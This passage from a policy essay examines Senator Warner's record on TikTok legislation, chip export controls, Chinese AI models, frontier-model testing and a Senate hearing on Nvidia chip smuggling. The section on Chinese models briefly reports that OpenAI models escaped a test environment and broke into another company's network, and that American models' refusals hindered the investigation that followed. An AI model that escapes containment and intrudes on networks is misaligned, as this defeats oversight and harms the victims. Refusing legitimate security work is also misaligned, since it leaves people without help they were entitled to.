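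In practice the risk to an ordinary user was probably small. A viewer at home could do little to violate an order aimed at app stores, and prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness. But the Freedom of the Press Foundation was right that courts put a law's words above its authors' intentions. One sentence exempting individual users would have removed the risk. In July 2023 Warner said the sponsors had amendments to make this "explicitly clear", according to Reuters' *US lawmakers considering changes to TikTok bill* (2023).

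### From a general power to a law about TikTok

By then the bill was in trouble. The White House had endorsed it on its first day, as Fortune (2023) reported, and its sponsors grew from 12 senators to 27. But its last recorded action, according to BillTrack50, was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it. Neither the committee nor the full Senate voted on it.

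Warner said in October 2023 that TikTok's spending had "blown out of the water" the effort to pass the bill, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The lobbying surely hurt, but it doesn't explain why civil-liberties groups and Heritage objected to the bill's text. In Congress, House Republicans preferred more direct action against TikTok, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, planned to show its members her own proposal after the August recess, according to Gutelle (2023).

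Congress chose the company-by-company approach instead. In March 2024 the House took up a bill requiring TikTok to separate from its Chinese owner or leave the American market. The House Energy and Commerce Committee promoted that choice in *WSJ Editorial Board* (2024). Warner backed the bill, and President Biden signed it that April as part of a larger package. The law gave ByteDance about nine months to sell, after which app stores and hosting companies would face fines for serving TikTok. It did not penalize users. It also let the president act against other apps under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control, but only large ones where users share content with each other, so it probably wouldn't cover the imagined AI assistant.

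The courts upheld the law aimed at TikTok, although Warner and Thune had warned that judges would probably strike down such a law. The appeals court in Washington rejected the argument that Congress was unconstitutionally punishing a single company, and on 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge. The justices relied on the danger of China collecting Americans' data, and did not need to decide whether fear of manipulated videos would have been enough.

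Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Warner called the delays unlawful in April 2025 and said a sale would be a sham if Beijing still controlled the algorithm that picks users' videos. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data protection and algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 percent, while ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data but licenses it from ByteDance. This arrangement meets Warner's test only partly, at best, and the law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm.

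### The office that does the reviews

The RESTRICT Act's failure makes the older Commerce power, and the officials who use it, more important. On 12 February 2026 Warner and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the ICTS office. They cited reports that its executive director, Elizabeth Cannon, had resigned under pressure from senior Trump officials, shortly after one of her deputies went on administrative leave. According to *Warner, Warren Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials* (2026), from Warner's office, they asked who had ordered the dismissals, who now ran the office and whether any investigations had been delayed. They requested answers by 4 March.

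The senators took the departures as a sign that standing up to China was "not a priority of this Administration". Their better evidence was that the office had not issued two expected rules, one on connected trucks and buses and the other on Chinese drones. The RESTRICT Act would not have solved this problem. It told the secretary to act against undue risks but let the secretary decide what counted as one, and it allowed lawsuits only over actions the government had taken. A secretary who wanted to avoid a fight with Beijing could have found no undue risk, and nobody could have challenged that finding in court.

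## Chip exports, Chinese AI and the protection of American models

Besides reviewing foreign technology, BIS licenses exports. An exporter that wants to sell a restricted AI chip to China has to apply for a license and tell BIS who will use the chip and for what. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

A firm on the Entity List needs a licence to receive American technology, often including goods that other Chinese firms can buy freely. But the list has a large gap, because an unlisted trading firm can still legally buy for its own use even if a listed company owns 60 percent of it. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council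 official, gave that testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June.

Cloud computing leaves another gap in export controls, which traditionally apply when a chip crosses a border. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. Feith complained that nobody had fixed this. But since 19 November, a Commerce rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

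### Did Warner oppose the H200 sale?

The Trump administration changed its chip export policy several times in 2025. In April it blocked exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. In December it approved exports of the H200, which Feith describes as far beyond anything China can make at scale.

Warner responded on 9 December that the AI contest with China "will boil down to whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally", according to his office. He included software tools and cloud infrastructure in that ecosystem, along with chips. He feared that the United States would fall behind "up and down the AI stack", which runs from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. He called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional" and said it had no coherent strategy.

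Warner clearly disapproved of the sale, but he did not say it should be blocked. He didn't ask Trump to reverse the decision or Congress to overturn it, and he proposed no limit on how powerful an exported chip could be. Four months earlier, he had warned that unrestrained sales of advanced chips to China would undercut investment at home, but "unrestrained" leaves room for some sales. He seems to have objected to selling chips without a plan, while leaving open whether a good plan would include selling them. In May 2026, before Trump's summit in Beijing, he again warned against trading "lasting American strength for a short-term political win" (McMorris, 2026, *Top Senate Intelligence Democrat Warns Trump Ahead of Beijing Trip*).

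### Adoption or denial

Nvidia shares Warner's premise that the contest is about ecosystems, and Warner has cited the company as acknowledging this. But Nvidia uses the premise to argue for selling chips to China. Programmers who learn Nvidia's tools tend to keep using them, so if China runs on Nvidia chips, it isn't building up Huawei's alternative.

Feith also wants the American AI stack to dominate world markets, but he doesn't count China among the markets worth winning. He thinks that computing power will probably decide the contest and that American chips would help Chinese firms train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both to other countries. An American chipmaker could then gain market share in China while American model and cloud companies lost it everywhere else.

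His numbers support a fairly strong near-term case for denying China advanced chips. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The Institute for Progress, a think tank he cites, expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. At those volumes Huawei would struggle to supply China, let alone the rest of the world.

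Elizabeth Warren has added an argument about scarcity. Days before the H200 decision, she wanted Huang to explain publicly why Nvidia would favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the same chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Scarcity is a real problem for Nvidia's argument because, when every advanced chip has a waiting buyer, a sale to China mostly changes who gets the chip rather than enlarging the American ecosystem.

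Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, since programmers' habits could outlast the shortage. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls, so controls can't be driving its self-reliance. That shows China would have pursued its own chips anyway, but controls may still have made it try harder.

The H200 decision has been a disappointing test for both sides. China had received none of the chips by April 2026. The administration granted licences in May, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei chips, and that other buyers may be waiting for better Nvidia chips or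 already getting them by other routes. If he is right about Beijing, Washington can't get Chinese labs to adopt Nvidia chips just by permitting sales.

Warner agrees with Nvidia that American hardware has to lead and that developers' choices matter. He shares Feith's concern for the whole stack, and Warren's distrust of export policy made through deals. These positions don't determine which chips he would let China buy. His 2019 support for selling American components for Huawei's handsets is a weak guide, because a handset chip doesn't help its buyer train a rival AI model.

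### American firms in open-source and standards groups

On 30 September 2025, Warner wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a less familiar kind of technology transfer, in which American companies work alongside Chinese ones in open-source projects and standards groups. *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025), from his office, summarises the letter.

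His main example was RISC-V, an open design for the basic instructions a processor follows. Any company can build chips on it without paying licence fees. RISC-V began as an American academic project, but its governing foundation is now in Switzerland, and Chinese firms hold nearly half of the board seats. Huawei and the chip designer Phytium have governance roles even though both are on the Entity List. Warner saw the same trend at the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used software for building AI models, and at the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes standards for data centre networks.

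Warner wanted BIS to keep its policy of leaving most open-source technology outside export controls. But he asked it to apply its authority over "deemed exports" to corporate groups that he considered open source in name only and compared to "economic cartels". Under that authority, an American company can need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national, even if nothing leaves the country.

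Warner has a point that it is inconsistent for the government to restrict sales to Huawei while American engineers help it shape the next generation of chips. But his remedy fits poorly with his worry that China was sending large numbers of engineers to the 5G standards bodies. If BIS limits what Americans contribute, the Chinese members will have more influence over the result. China could also keep using any specification a group has already published. Warner conceded that Chinese participation "may be unavoidable". BIS would still need a test for telling a cartel from an ordinary open-source project with large corporate members.

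### Chinese models

On 4 August 2026 Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration that Chinese AI models were "rapidly narrowing the performance gap" with American ones, and that many were cheap and easy to deploy. They also warned that these models might carry risks of censorship, espionage and intellectual property theft. Warner's office published the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

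The senators focused mainly on American policy. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. The senators accepted that the security concern might have been real, but argued that customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable may choose a Chinese one.

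This adoption argument is stronger for models than for chips, because Huawei can't make enough chips for the world, but anyone can copy a model released for download. A company in Brazil could even run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware, in which case the United States would be ahead in chips but behind in models.

The letter's evidence of actual switching to Chinese models is thin. The senators noted that shares in a Chinese lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order, but a share price reflects what investors expect. Their other example came from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. That company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models' refusals hindered the work. The Chinese model did fill a gap left by those refusals, but the senators only suggested that government pressure had made American labs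 too cautious.

A week before the letter, Warner discussed open-source models with Huang, who was in Washington to calm worries about Chinese competition. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had just released a powerful open model, Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

### Mandatory testing and theft by foreign adversaries

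Warner connected the safety of American models to competition with China in a Senate speech on 21 July 2026, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). He said that the same frontier models (the most capable of their time) that speed up science can also find software vulnerabilities and automate cyberattacks, and that hostile governments could steal them and use them for their own purposes. He concluded that the most advanced systems "deserve a higher standard of security before they are widely deployed".

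He introduced the Secure AI Development Act the same day. It would require the country's most advanced models to undergo testing in a secure environment before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). It would also strengthen protections against foreign adversaries' efforts to "exploit, steal, or compromise" American AI technologies and their supply chains. Companies would report safety incidents voluntarily, under a system modelled on aviation's.

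The mandatory test goes further than Warner's earlier proposals. In each of the previous three years, the Senate Intelligence Committee had passed an intelligence authorization bill with a provision directing the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate frontier models. Warner said Trump's allies had rejected the provision in 2024 and 2025. When Trump ordered a similar programme in June 2026, Warner welcomed it in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), seven weeks before proposing the mandatory test, and described the NSA's work as "voluntary partnerships" with developers.

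Testing a model before release does little to prevent distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. A rival can do this through an ordinary customer account after release, whereas stealing the model itself requires breaking into a company's computers. Feith calls distillation "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and says Chinese labs do it at scale. Warner did not mention it in the July speech, though the word "exploit" could cover it, depending on the bill's definitions. A separate bill that Feith supports, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would address distillation directly by identifying the foreign actors responsible and sharing information about them with American developers.

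Warner argues that safety rules don't have to slow the United States in its competition with China. When he announced the bills, he said the country could lead in AI and still have "commonsense rules of the road". In the speech, he compared AI with electricity, cars and aircraft, which he said flourished because rules gave people confidence in them. He described the agenda as "Not slowing innovation but guiding it".

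I would put more weight on that argument if it dealt with time.

A mandatory test delays a release, while a Chinese lab can publish its next model without waiting, and the summary of the bill gives no deadline for testers. The delay may well be worth it for a model that can break into networks. Warner's answer in the August letter was that American companies do better under predictable rules than unpredictable ones. That is plausible, but the effect on companies also depends on who runs the tests. In June he worried that the administration would use testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. Officials would have more leverage to do that if companies could not refuse the test.

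### The hearing on smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee, on which Warner sits, questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips reaching China illegally. Feith cites an estimate that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power, though the range is so wide that this share is only a rough guide.

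Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect its former head, Alice Huang, of ties to Chinese intelligence. Senators wanted to know whether her personal relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had given her access to chips or secrets.

Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a long supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers that then sell to data centres and cloud companies (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Decoding Fox News, 2026). He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them (*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors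 got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some boxes. Nvidia has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate its chips. Huang also denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information.

Huang's defence of Megaspeed was limited. Nvidia had compared the chips at Megaspeed's sites with its own shipping records and found no evidence of diversion. But Huang told Senator Chris Van Hollen that Nvidia was still learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press and had not determined how its advanced Blackwell chips got to China.

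No one has established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone compromised Nvidia's secrets, as IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) noted in November. He faces no criminal charges, though the Justice Department never opened a formal inquiry. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

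In his best-reported comment on the hearing, Warner called Nvidia "the central bank of all of the circular financing" in AI and said that if it shut down because people couldn't trust Jensen Huang, the damage might exceed that of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Olivia Rinaldi of CBS News posted the remarks, and Raw Story's *'Dramatic' economic meltdown in view after disastrous Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) relayed them.

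The comparison with a central bank had appeared two weeks earlier in a Wall Street Journal headline, *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). The article reports that Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips, and that it has built a portfolio of more than $100 billion through at least 293 deals since 2023. For example, it owns 10 percent of CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. If Nvidia stopped investing, some of its customers would have less money for chips, and Nvidia's sales would suffer.

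An AI bust could hurt a lot of investors, but the economist Jason Furman expects that it probably would not cause another crisis like 2008. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026) worries about circular financing too, but takes some comfort from how many other people share that worry, since the worst financial crises start with assets that everyone considers safe. Warner hedged his own comparison with "almost perhaps potentially". His warning complicates any punishment for smuggling, because a penalty severe enough to cripple Nvidia could bring about the collapse he fears.

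### The pending chip bills

Three bills before Congress would tighten the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law limits on exports of the most capable chips, and would require Commerce to notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would push allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions, and would apply American controls to their companies if they refused. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report diversions.

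Industry groups oppose the tracking requirement partly because they think it would discourage foreign adoption of American chips. They told congressional leaders that it would harm diplomacy by "reinforcing the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted", Roll Call reported. Foreign buyers may dislike a chip that reports its location, but Nvidia has already deployed its own location technology, which makes it harder to argue that tracking itself would drive customers away.

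Warner took no position on any of the three bills in his July speech or the August letter, though AI OVERWATCH would address his complaint about haphazard, transactional licensing. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has called for all three to pass.

None of these bills is law yet. In September, Republicans agreed to put the chip-tracking and equipment bills into a large amendment to the annual defence bill, which then stalled until after the elections. Warren told the December hearing that Huang had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill. At the same hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the current defence bill should include his colleagues' export-control bills. At the start of December, lawmakers were still waiting for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval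 to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
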